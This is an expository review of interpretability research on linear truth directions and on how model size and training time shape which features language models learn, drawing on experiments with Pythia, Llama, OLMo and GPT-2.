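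Another theorem shows that gradient descent can produce the pattern in the table, apart from very small errors, in a version of the model without position markers. Starting from zero weights, two large steps on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second are enough.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of such models, including the token vectors and the attention. The main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 256-dimensional activations, and 99% of the training examples were true. Throughout training, they tested linear probes on equal numbers of true and false examples.

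The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorized attribute a probability close to 1 even after a false pair, when the second attribute was random. True and false examples abruptly became linearly separable at the second subject only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false pair. As in the theory, probes succeeded only after normalization. Before it, they did no better than always guessing the more common class.

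Separation took longer when false examples were rarer, but it still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true. At ρ = 1, where there are no false examples, the theory predicts the same pattern of weights, and the simplified model did learn to separate true from false pairs, but the fully trained model did not. The likely reason is that the simplified model must attend equally to every token. A model that can adjust its attention learns to attend only to the second subject, because the first pair never helps predict the second. The activation at the second subject then contains no information about whether the first pair was true. Ravfogel and colleagues derive this shift of attention for ρ = 1, but do not explain why the separation still appears when ρ is slightly lower.

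The size of the activations also mattered. With 64 or more dimensions, the final AUROC at the second subject was between 0.75 and 0.96 for 512 to 4,096 subjects. With 32 dimensions, it stayed at about 0.5. Here, a smaller model lacks an abstract feature that slightly larger ones acquire from the same data. But the published results do not show how well the 32-dimensional models memorized the facts, so these models may have lacked the facts rather than the step of comparing them.

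Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims such as where someone was born or which language they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, and always paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. Small transformers with MLPs also memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. But each model trained on a single type of fact, so the experiment does not show that a direction learned from birthplaces would work for languages. Transfer between topics is the main evidence that Llama-2 has a truth direction, and experiments testing the theory have not yet reproduced it.

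### Tests on pretrained models

If the hypothesis applies to large models, false statements in a prompt should make a model less likely to complete the next statement correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with statements about which language a person speaks. After two false statements, the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. When they added three times the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at layer 11, this probability tended to rise, even after false statements.

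Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. A model given two examples of people paired with the wrong language may continue the pattern, whether or not falsehoods cluster in its training text. The published comparison also did not include a random direction of the same length as a control.

Their closest test of the two phases used saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI. Each prompt joined four statements. The first three, the context, were either all true or all false. "Facts recalled" is the share of final statements that the model completed correctly. The entropy gap is how much less certain the model was after a false context than after a true one. The probe had to detect whether the context was true.

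| Training step | Facts recalled | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases here, because the entropy gap keeps widening after recall levels off. The table supports this only weakly. Between steps 1,000 and 20,000, recall made about 75% of its total gain and the probe about 79%, so truth became decodable alongside the facts rather than after them. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. That is plausible, and tracking each fact separately could test it. If the theory is right, a model should first recall a given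 fact and only later separate true from false statements about it.

Pythia also differs from the small models in how the separation arises. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization creates it in Pythia, the only large model where they looked for this step. Instead, truth became gradually easier to decode over many layers. They present their mechanism, which is distinguished by the normalization step, as one possible route to a truth direction.

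## Surface features in small models, abstract features in large ones

Tracking truth probably improves a language model's predictions only slightly, whereas knowing which words go together helps in almost every sentence. A small model might therefore use its limited capacity to learn word associations and never represent truth. Marks and Tegmark suggested in 2023 that small models represent "surface-level characteristics of their inputs", while large ones linearly represent more abstract concepts, potentially including truth. A looser version of the claim is that small models learn local features first, but "local" and "first" can each mean several things.

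### What "local" and "first" can mean

A feature can be local in three senses. It may depend on one token or a few neighboring ones, it may be tied to wording so that a paraphrase changes it, or it may help predict the next token but little beyond that. The table applies these senses to four features of statements about numbers and cities.

| Feature | Depends on a short span? | Depends only on wording? | Helps predict the next token? |
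|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "eighty" | Yes | Yes | Mainly right after "eighty" |
| Is negated | Usually | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Associates Beijing with China | Only if the names are close together | No | Yes, after "Beijing is in" |
| Is true | No | No | Rarely |

"Contains the word 'eighty'" is a local feature in every sense, and "is true" is an abstract one. Negation and the association between Beijing and China are harder to classify. A probe can detect negation from the word "not", but "Beijing lies outside China" is also a denial and doesn't contain that word. The association persists when the wording changes, and the model must have learned it from other texts, so it isn't a surface feature. Yet it is one of the most useful features for predicting the next token. Evidence that small models mainly learn features that help predict the next token would therefore not show that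 they mainly learn surface features.

"First" can mean in smaller models, in earlier layers or earlier in training. Determining the order of learning requires checkpoints saved during training. Comparing finished models of different sizes is not enough, because a 7B model is not equivalent to a partly trained 70B model. Comparing layers is not enough either, because a 70B model may detect "eighty" in its early layers and truth in later ones regardless of which it learned first.

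### Number comparisons in three Llama-2 models

The main evidence about size comes from Marks and Tegmark's plots of the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, which use the top two principal components of each Llama-2 model's activations. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by words such as "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each set, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both sets.

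A feature for "the first number is larger" would explain the 13B pattern.

| Statement | First number is larger | Comparison word | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two. | Yes | larger | Yes |
| Fifty-two is larger than sixty-one. | No | larger | No |
| Sixty-one is smaller than fifty-two. | Yes | smaller | No |
| Fifty-two is smaller than sixty-one. | No | smaller | Yes |

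This feature agrees with truth in the first two rows and disagrees in the last two. It is more abstract than the presence of "eighty", because the model has to compare two quantities. To get truth, the model must also combine that comparison with the word "larger" or "smaller". Like the color of an Othello disc, truth here is a product of two features, so no weighted sum of them can equal it. The single direction in the 70B plot therefore shows that the model has already combined the two.

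Marks and Tegmark concluded that models may "hierarchically develop" more general abstractions as they grow, and perhaps also from layer to layer within one model. They based this hypothesis on plots of three fully trained models and did not observe any of them during training.

### What a principal-component plot can hide

A plot of the top two principal components can omit a feature that the model represents if other features vary more. If a yes/no feature is present in a share q of the statements and separates them by a distance g, it contributes a variance of q(1 − q)g². Truth has q = 0.5, which gives 0.25g². About 36% of the number statements contain "eighty", which gives 0.23g². If the two directions are at right angles, "eighty" contributes more variance than truth once its distance is about 4% greater. "Fifty", "sixty", "seventy" and "ninety" could also take up one of the top two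 components, so a small change in the relative strength of these features could remove truth from the plot.

The 13B model's plot shows no common direction for the two kinds of comparison, yet probes trained on both kinds transferred to Spanish translations. The model must have had some direction shared by true comparisons and true translations, even though another feature dominated the plot. For the same reason, the clusters around "eighty" are weak evidence that the 7B model has no truth direction.

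The probes give some support to the claim about size. They transferred less well between topics in the 7B model than in the larger two, and the mass-mean probe did worse there than logistic regression and CCS. Marks and Tegmark point out that larger models' better judgment of statements doesn't by itself explain this, because a model could judge each topic well and still use a separate direction for each. But the 7B model, like the 13B model, collected information about the whole statement, not only nearby words, at the statement's final period.

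### Places and dates by model size

Gurnee and Tegmark found gradual improvement rather than a change from one kind of feature to another. The table shows the R² of their linear probes for each Llama-2 model, and the proximity error from their holdout test, where guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| List | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Held-out error, 7B | Held-out error, 13B | Held-out error, 70B |
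|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

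R² rises with model size on every list. From 7B to 70B, the variance the probe leaves unexplained falls by about a quarter for world places and by nearly half for artworks. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, based on the New York results, that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. However, none of the New York scores is clearly above the spelling baseline, so the improvement on New York may come from larger models making better use of the names.

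The held-out errors are a better test of whether larger models have a more abstract arrangement of places. For countries and US states, these errors hardly change as the number of parameters grows tenfold. A probe on the larger model predicts coordinates more accurately when its training data includes other places from the same country, but it locates a held-out country little better than a probe on the 7B model does. This looks more like additional knowledge about individual places than a more general map. The errors for artworks and headlines fall by about a quarter, which is stronger evidence that larger models have a better timeline.

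### Size and training data

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested six Pythia models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger Pythia models did better too, but Llama-2-7B did much better than the largest of them, which is about the same size. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and Pythia on 300 billion. The families also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

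Size and data are hard to separate when models come from different families. The Llama-2 models were trained on the same amount of text, but training the 70B model took roughly ten times as much computation as training the 7B model. The results show that a larger model gains more from the same text, but a 7B model might still learn the same features if it were trained on more text.

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues probed small language models for the coordinates of cities and called the amount of geography in them "limited". Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the models' size, since the largest had 345 million parameters. The gap between Pythia and Llama-2 suggests that training data could have contributed to this earlier result too.

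Newer models make it less plausible that a general truth direction appears only above a fixed model size. The one that Bürger and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B works for both "larger" and "smaller" statements, whereas the plot of the older, larger Llama-2-13B showed no shared direction. The methods differ, since Bürger and colleagues used labels to find their direction, but their result still shows that truth can be linearly decoded across both kinds of statement in Llama-3-8B.

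### An apparent threshold in Pythia

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, reported a much sharper effect of size. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions through ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the 12B model. A language model labeled the resulting features with phrases such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Business and Economic Dynamics", and the researchers kept the features whose labels best predicted when they were active.

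Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of these features. The next largest model, with 410 million, activated about 95%. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the smaller models use their parameters for frequent surface statistics and have no capacity for the richer concepts.

The experiment can't establish this, because all the features came from the 12B model. The researchers compared the models by rotating each smaller model's activations to match the 12B model's as closely as possible. On one measure of how well the distances between texts matched, where 1 is perfect, the 14M model scored only 0.34, and scores also rose sharply from 410M onward. The jump may therefore reflect how closely a model resembles the largest one. A small model could represent physics along a direction that the rotation doesn't align with the 12B model's direction, and the method would count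 the feature as missing.

Training a separate autoencoder or probe on each model would avoid this problem. Gurnee and Tegmark trained separate probes, and their Pythia models also included the 160M and 410M sizes. They reported that accuracy increased with size, but described no comparable threshold. They probed for places and dates rather than school subjects, so both results could be right. Sawmya and colleagues did not measure surface features, so their study doesn't show what the smaller models represented instead.

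### Truth directions in small models

If only large models represented truth, probes for it should fail in models with fewer than a few billion parameters. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested 14 models with between about 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. It used 250 pairs of sentences from CounterFact, with the two sentences in each pair differing only in one attribute that made one of them false. The activation came from the period that ended each sentence, so the last token could not reveal which sentence was true.

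Vicidomini subtracted the false activation from the true one in each pair and used the direction in which these differences were largest. The table compares this direction with an ordinary linear probe for seven of the base models. "Facts completed" is the share of 200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

| Model | Facts completed (%) | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, linear probe |
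|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36 | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33 | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36 | 0.777 | 0.875 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models have higher scores, but they also know more of the facts. No probe can separate true from false statements about a fact that the model never learned. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B did know, the single direction reached 0.938 and the linear probe 0.989. Small models therefore score low on CounterFact at least partly because they don't know the facts. Scores also depend on the model family. OLMo-2-1B has about twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B and completed more facts, but its probe did much worse.

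All of these sentences were affirmative, so the probes could have detected association instead of truth. Vicidomini addressed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding negated versions of the facts. A direction learned from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, a reversal like the one in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging this direction with one learned from negated sentences raised the AUROC on negated facts to 0.954. So even this 1.5-billion-parameter model had a direction that took both the fact and the "not" into account.

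This test held out facts rather than whole topics, so it doesn't show how widely the direction applies. Poulis and colleagues found that a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters also passed tests with "not" and "and", though only on cities. Together, these results rule out the claim that models of this size represent only surface features. They don't show whether the same truth direction works for more subjects in larger models.

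### Layers of a 3B and a 70B model

Marks and Tegmark extended their hypothesis to the layers of a single model because city statements in Llama-2-13B went through similar stages. Bogdan (2025) ran a broader test in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, training linear classifiers and regressions on short texts at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Some detected a property of one item, such as whether an apple is edible. Others detected a relation between two items, such as "church" and "organ", or whether an analogy between two pairs was valid, as in "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

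Properties of single items were clearest in layers 2 to 7 of 28, relations in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This supports the idea that features become more abstract with depth, although the last two ranges overlap. Whether surface features come before all of these is less clear. Bogdan called the grammar results inconclusive. Some grammatical distinctions were clearest in layers 3 to 5, but the difference between simple and perfect tenses kept getting clearer until layer 14.

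Later layers can also hold information from farther back without making it more abstract. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after "An organ and a church", late layers at the end of the filler still indicated whether the two items were related. The filler increased the distance without changing the relation, so range and abstraction need separate tests.

In the 70B model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, relations and analogies were clearest in layers 12 to 16 of 80, became less clear, and then peaked again in layers 25 to 33. As a share of total depth, the second peak is close to where relations peaked in the 3B model, so the early peak is the unusual one. Bogdan speculates that the larger model may run two hierarchies, one for the immediate phrase and one for the wider context.

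In one of these tests, Bogdan trained classifiers on herbivores to detect whether an animal would eat a food, then tested them on carnivores, or the reverse. A classifier that detected only whether the food was a plant would give wrong answers for the second group. As with "larger" and "smaller", the right answer depends on a combination of two properties. The 70B model did better than the 3B model on this test and on the harder analogies, but the two did about equally well on simpler relations, as the claim about size predicts. But only the 70B model had been trained further to follow instructions, so size may not be the only cause.

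### Distances between activations

A May 2026 preprint by Xu, *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, seemed to offer more general evidence that a model's size affects what its representations are organized for. Xu compared the distances between activations with the directions the model uses to score the next token. In seven Pythia models and three others, the distances matched these directions more closely than they matched random ones. According to the abstract, small models lost this alignment during training, while large models kept it.

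If "local" means useful for the next token, this result counts against the usual claim, because the distances in small models were less organized around the next token. But the result needs caution because a later version of the preprint has a different title and argument, and its abstract no longer includes the claim about size. In that version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu shows that distance can be misleading. Some changes to the final activation barely move the scores of most tokens but determine which of two leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", scores higher. On average, these changes affected the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. The effect appeared in all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

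*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Parameter count alone only weakly predicted this resemblance. In a pair of models specialized in mathematics, the 7B model was less treelike than the smaller one on every kind of text. The result doesn't support the idea that representations generally become more hierarchical with size, though treelike distances are only one possible sign of hierarchy.

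### Why a small model would keep the most useful features

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark (2023), offers a theory of what a small model leaves out. It treats a model's knowledge and skills as separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. In the simplest version, every prediction depends on one quantum, and a few quanta are needed far more often than the rest. The share of predictions that need the kth most common one is

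p_k ∝ 1/k^(1+α)

Suppose that the average loss on these predictions is b without the quantum and a with it. A model with room for n quanta then does best by holding the n most common ones, and its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. If α = 1, ten quanta leave about 5.8% of predictions uncovered and a hundred leave about 0.6%. If the number of quanta grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss falls as a power of model size, which is what researchers observe.

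The theory also explains how sudden and gradual changes can coexist. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data made of many separate puzzles. The networks solved individual puzzles fairly abruptly, and the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. An R² over thousands of places is also an average, so it could rise smoothly even if a model learned each place all at once. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this theory to explain why they expect larger models to have finer maps.

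But the theory ranks quanta by how often they help, not by how abstract they are. A feature for truth could help with text on any subject, while one for "eighty" helps only where that word appears. If some quanta reduce the loss more than others each time they are used, that also affects the order. In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, detecting falsehood reduced the loss only slightly when false examples were rare, and it required knowing the facts first. So a truth feature may well be learned late, but the theory predicts this only with added assumptions about how useful the feature is and what must be learned before it.

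### Rare tasks in models of different sizes

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) presents a related theory in which complexity matters as well as frequency. In its simplified model, a network with N internal dimensions learns several tasks, each of which needs several features. A feature's value is the task's frequency times the feature's contribution to that task, and the best network keeps the N most valuable features.

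Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's most important feature has a value of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A network with four dimensions therefore represents none of the rare task's features, even with unlimited data and even though it could easily learn that task if trained on it alone.

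Huang and colleagues also explain why a small network fails to build up knowledge of a rare task. Each example of the rare task changes the network a little, but updates from common tasks undo the change before the next example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weaker and the change lasts.

To test this, the researchers trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks at controlled frequencies. The first task was similar to the "larger than" statements. The researchers gave 100 arbitrary tokens a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. The second was modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 examples of each task for testing, so a model could not succeed on the test by memorizing the other half.

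Only the larger models learned the tasks when the tasks were rare. When a model did learn to compare the tokens, it represented their hidden order along a single direction in its first layer. This direction formed faster in larger models and in models trained on the task more often. The predicted interference also appeared. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction of change for the comparison task by 0.10 on average, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, though the overlap varied widely. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the overlap was close to zero.

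This is the cleanest evidence that size affects which features a model acquires, because Huang and colleagues controlled both the model family and the frequency of the task. The study also shows that more frequent examples can partly make up for having fewer parameters. Huang and colleagues tested no models above 4 billion parameters and didn't compare surface features with abstract ones of equal frequency. They say their account complements explanations based on what a network can express or how efficiently it learns from data. Their results support the claim that small models miss rare or complex features, which will often, but not always, be abstract.

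## The order in which features appear during training

Several studies of the order of learning use EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have 154 published checkpoints from step 0 (before any training) to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens. The models change a lot in the first 1,000 steps, which use less than 1% of the training text.

### Word frequencies come first

The most local way to predict text is to count words. A unigram model gives each token the same probability everywhere, equal to its share of all text. A bigram model uses the last token and the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. Following earlier work by Choshen, Belrose and others, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, measured how closely two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, matched such counts during training. Their measure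 was the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

where P is the model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution in a sample of 10 million tokens. It is zero when the two match. In the bigram comparison, both distributions depend only on the last token, so P is an average of the model's predictions over all the texts in which that token comes last.

That average affects what the measure can show. Suppose only "York" and "Zealand" follow "New". Half the cases are in American news, where "York" follows 90% of the time, and half are in rugby reports, where it follows 10% of the time, so the two words are equally common overall. The table compares three models, using logarithms to base 2.

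| Model | P("York") in American news | P("York") in rugby reports | Average | Divergence (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Bigram | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the topic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The divergence is zero for both the bigram model and the model that uses the topic, so a low divergence shows only that a model has learned the word-pair frequencies. The loss shows whether the model has learned more, because a model that uses only those frequencies can't get its loss below their entropy, which is 1 bit here.

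In both Pythia models, the unigram and bigram divergences fell quickly to low values, and at about the same time the training loss approached the corresponding entropies. Early in training, the models had therefore learned the frequencies of words and word pairs and little else. The larger model also went through this phase, so learning local statistics first is not unique to small models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes consistent evidence from a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, in which the circuits for various tasks appeared after similar numbers of training steps in models of different sizes.

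### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint finds features for that checkpoint only, and nothing connects them with the features of the next one. Ge and colleagues therefore used a crosscoder, which has one list of feature strengths for all checkpoints but a separate dictionary of vectors for each. If a_θ(x) is the activation at checkpoint θ for a token x in its text, the crosscoder computes

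f(x) = σ(Σ_θ E_θ a_θ(x) + b)

â_θ(x) = D_θ f(x) + c_θ

The function σ sets weak features to zero, and â_θ(x) is the reconstruction of the activation. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and strong features with long dictionary vectors. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, its best vector there is nearly zero. The length of the vector therefore indicates when the feature appears. As a check, the researchers trained linear probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes' errors fell as the vectors grew, with an average correlation of −0.87.

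They applied the method to the middle layer of each model at 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Some features already existed in the untrained network. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features existed from the start. The network's design gives every token its own random vector before training, so even an untrained network has different activations for "eighty" and "ninety". This is partly why features of single tokens come first.

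Most other features began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, features changed direction so sharply that their new vectors were nearly at right angles to their old ones. After that they rotated slowly, and most of them lasted. A probe fitted at step 500 would therefore probably fail at step 5,000, even if the feature exists at both steps.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much room the features take up. They gave each feature i a dimensionality of

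‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where w_i is its dictionary vector and ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. Five vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon have a dimensionality of 0.4 each, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions they share. If all five pointed the same way, each would have 0.2 and the total would be only 1. In both Pythia models the total first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller one. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the old features are squeezed together to make room for the new ones.

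### Which features form early

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An induction feature helps the model complete a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later repeats "Mrs", the feature is active at the second "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely.

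The usual mechanism for this requires two attention layers. At "Dalloway", the first layer adds the information that the preceding token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the next layer attends to a position with that information and copies the token there, "Dalloway". The second step depends on the first, which is a reason to expect the local feature to appear first, regardless of how often each feature occurs in text.

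The same dependence appears in grammar. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Ge and colleagues compared such sentences with versions whose subject was switched between singular and plural, and estimated how much each feature in Pythia-160M affected the choice of verb. Features for plural nouns appeared first in training, followed later by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance, so these features affect its output.

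The result was weaker in a broader test, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the complexity of 100 random features in Pythia-160M from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts). The correlation between complexity and the step at which a feature reached its peak was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Because most features began to form at about the same time, the correlation may reflect how long features take to reach full strength more than which ones start first.

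Features often form abruptly during training, but some form gradually. Sawmya and colleagues, who found a sharp threshold in model size, also report clear thresholds in training time for features from several domains.

### Classes of verbs before individual verbs

A feature that depends on a single token can still apply to thousands of words, as "is a plural noun" does. So the early appearance of features with a short span doesn't show whether models learn about particular words before categories of words.

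The crosscoder study *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) suggests that small models learn local features first. It compared Pythia checkpoints taken after about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. One feature that the two early checkpoints share detects the fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Later features respond to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs (like "arrival"). This development continued after the model's accuracy had leveled off.

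Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied a model's predictions and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 450 training checkpoints of GPT-2 small on sentences cut off before a noun, such as "Toby accordingly goes to the". The noun should be a place after "goes to the" and a recipient after "gives to the". A model that learns word by word should first learn how "give" and "sell" are each used and only later treat them alike, whereas a model that learns categories should first separate verbs of giving from verbs of motion.

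To compare two verbs, they averaged the model's predictions over many sentences for each and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D_JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy. Suppose "family" and "airport" are the only possible nouns, and the model gives "family" a probability of 0.9 after "give", 0.7 after "sell" and 0.1 after "go". With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.03 between "give" and "sell" and 0.37 between "give" and "go".

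Jian and Manning then took the model to have begun learning the class when a verb's divergences from the other class became significantly larger than those from its own. They took it to have begun learning individual verbs when the average divergence within a class started to rise.

| Classes compared | Examples | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving and motion | give, sell; go, walk | Classes, by 50 steps |
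| Reciprocal and spraying | speak, meet; spray, load | Both at once |

Individual verbs did not come first in either comparison. Verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training, long after the difference between classes had peaked. The results were similar in three training runs, but a 50-step lead in only one of two comparisons is limited evidence for a general rule.

Their second experiment gives evidence about span, or how far back the relevant context lies. GPT-2 small first learned which verbs take an object, such as "astounded" but not "fallen", in fewer than 100 steps. It learned the verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. To learn about objects, the model needs little more than the verb just before the prediction. For the verb classes, it needs context from before "to the", because a bigram model would use only "the" and make the same prediction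 for every verb. For relative clauses, it needs context from further back still. In "The person that they sold the land to", for example, the word "that" near the beginning rules out another noun at the end. GPT-2 small therefore did learn local features first in terms of span, even though each construction seemed to apply to a whole class of words as soon as it appeared.

Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order could also reflect how often each construction occurs. They describe a 2023 study by Evanson and colleagues that found a similar order, but in which learning was gradual and parallel instead of happening in separate stages.

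### A memorizer with the same learning order

Jian and Manning tested whether a learner without categories could produce the result they found in GPT-2. They counted the words that occur near each verb and tracked these counts as they grew. In the counts, individual verbs diverged first, which did not happen in GPT-2, so they concluded that GPT-2 is biased toward abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied in *Exemplars in Disguise* (August 2026) that the outcome depends on how strongly the learner reacts to each observation. They simulated learners that estimate which nouns each verb takes using only examples of that verb. No information passes from "give" to "sell", so these learners have no verb classes.

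In the simplest version, each verb's predictions move smoothly from equal probabilities to their final values. A tenth of the way there, the probability of "family" in the example would be 0.54 after "give", 0.52 after "sell" and 0.46 after "go". The divergence between "give" and "go" is then 0.0032, already 16 times the 0.0002 between "give" and "sell". The test for classes depends only on which divergence is larger, so it can succeed almost immediately. The test for individual verbs requires the average divergence within a class to exceed a fixed threshold, which Houghton and Kapatsinski set at 0.01. Classes came first in 85% of 5,400 simulated runs, and individual verbs in 12%.

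A more realistic learner sees one random noun at a time. After n observations, it estimates the probability of a token as

(count + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the number of possible tokens, 1,000 in the simulations, and k controls how cautious the learner is. Before any observations, every token has a probability of 0.001. One observation raises this to 0.092 if k is 0.01, but only to 0.002 if k is 1. An incautious learner soon has quite different predictions for "give" and "sell", just because it happened to see different nouns after them.

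| k | Classes first (%) | Verbs first (%) | Tie (%) | Neither detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

So a pure memorizer can show either order. Jian and Manning used k = 0.5 for their counts, but with a different vocabulary, so that value is not directly comparable with the ones in the table.

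The reply shows that a bias toward abstraction can't be inferred from the order of the two events. It doesn't show that GPT-2 memorizes, and Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that it does. They used artificial verbs and did not simulate the order in which GPT-2 learned different constructions. They also doubt that a neural network's knowledge of a class can be separated from its knowledge of a word, since part of what characterizes "give" is what it has in common with "sell".

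A made-up verb would be a better test. If an early checkpoint learned from a few sentences that someone "blicked the book to the teacher", and then predicted "family" after "blicked to the", it would have to be using what it had learned about other verbs. A pure memorizer could not do this at any value of k.

### Features with no immediate use

The features discussed so far help a model predict the next word, but latitude and the truth of a sentence that has just ended seldom do. Rofin and colleagues examined how next-token training can produce features like latitude and truth.

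Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how a small change would affect the loss. Take the activation at "Lisbon" in a text that later names Portugal. A gradient can shape what the model computes there in three ways:

- Direct: the activation at "Lisbon" helps predict the token right after it.
- Pre-cached: attention at a later position reads the activation, which helps predict a later token such as "Portugal".
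- Shared: the model uses the same weights at every position, so a change that helps elsewhere also alters what it computes at "Lisbon".

To separate them, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with all paths through the chosen activation blocked. If L_j is the loss at position j, L_j^stop is the same loss with the paths blocked, and i is the position of "Lisbon", then

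direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop

pre-cached = Σ_(j>i) (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^stop

The three add up to the whole gradient.

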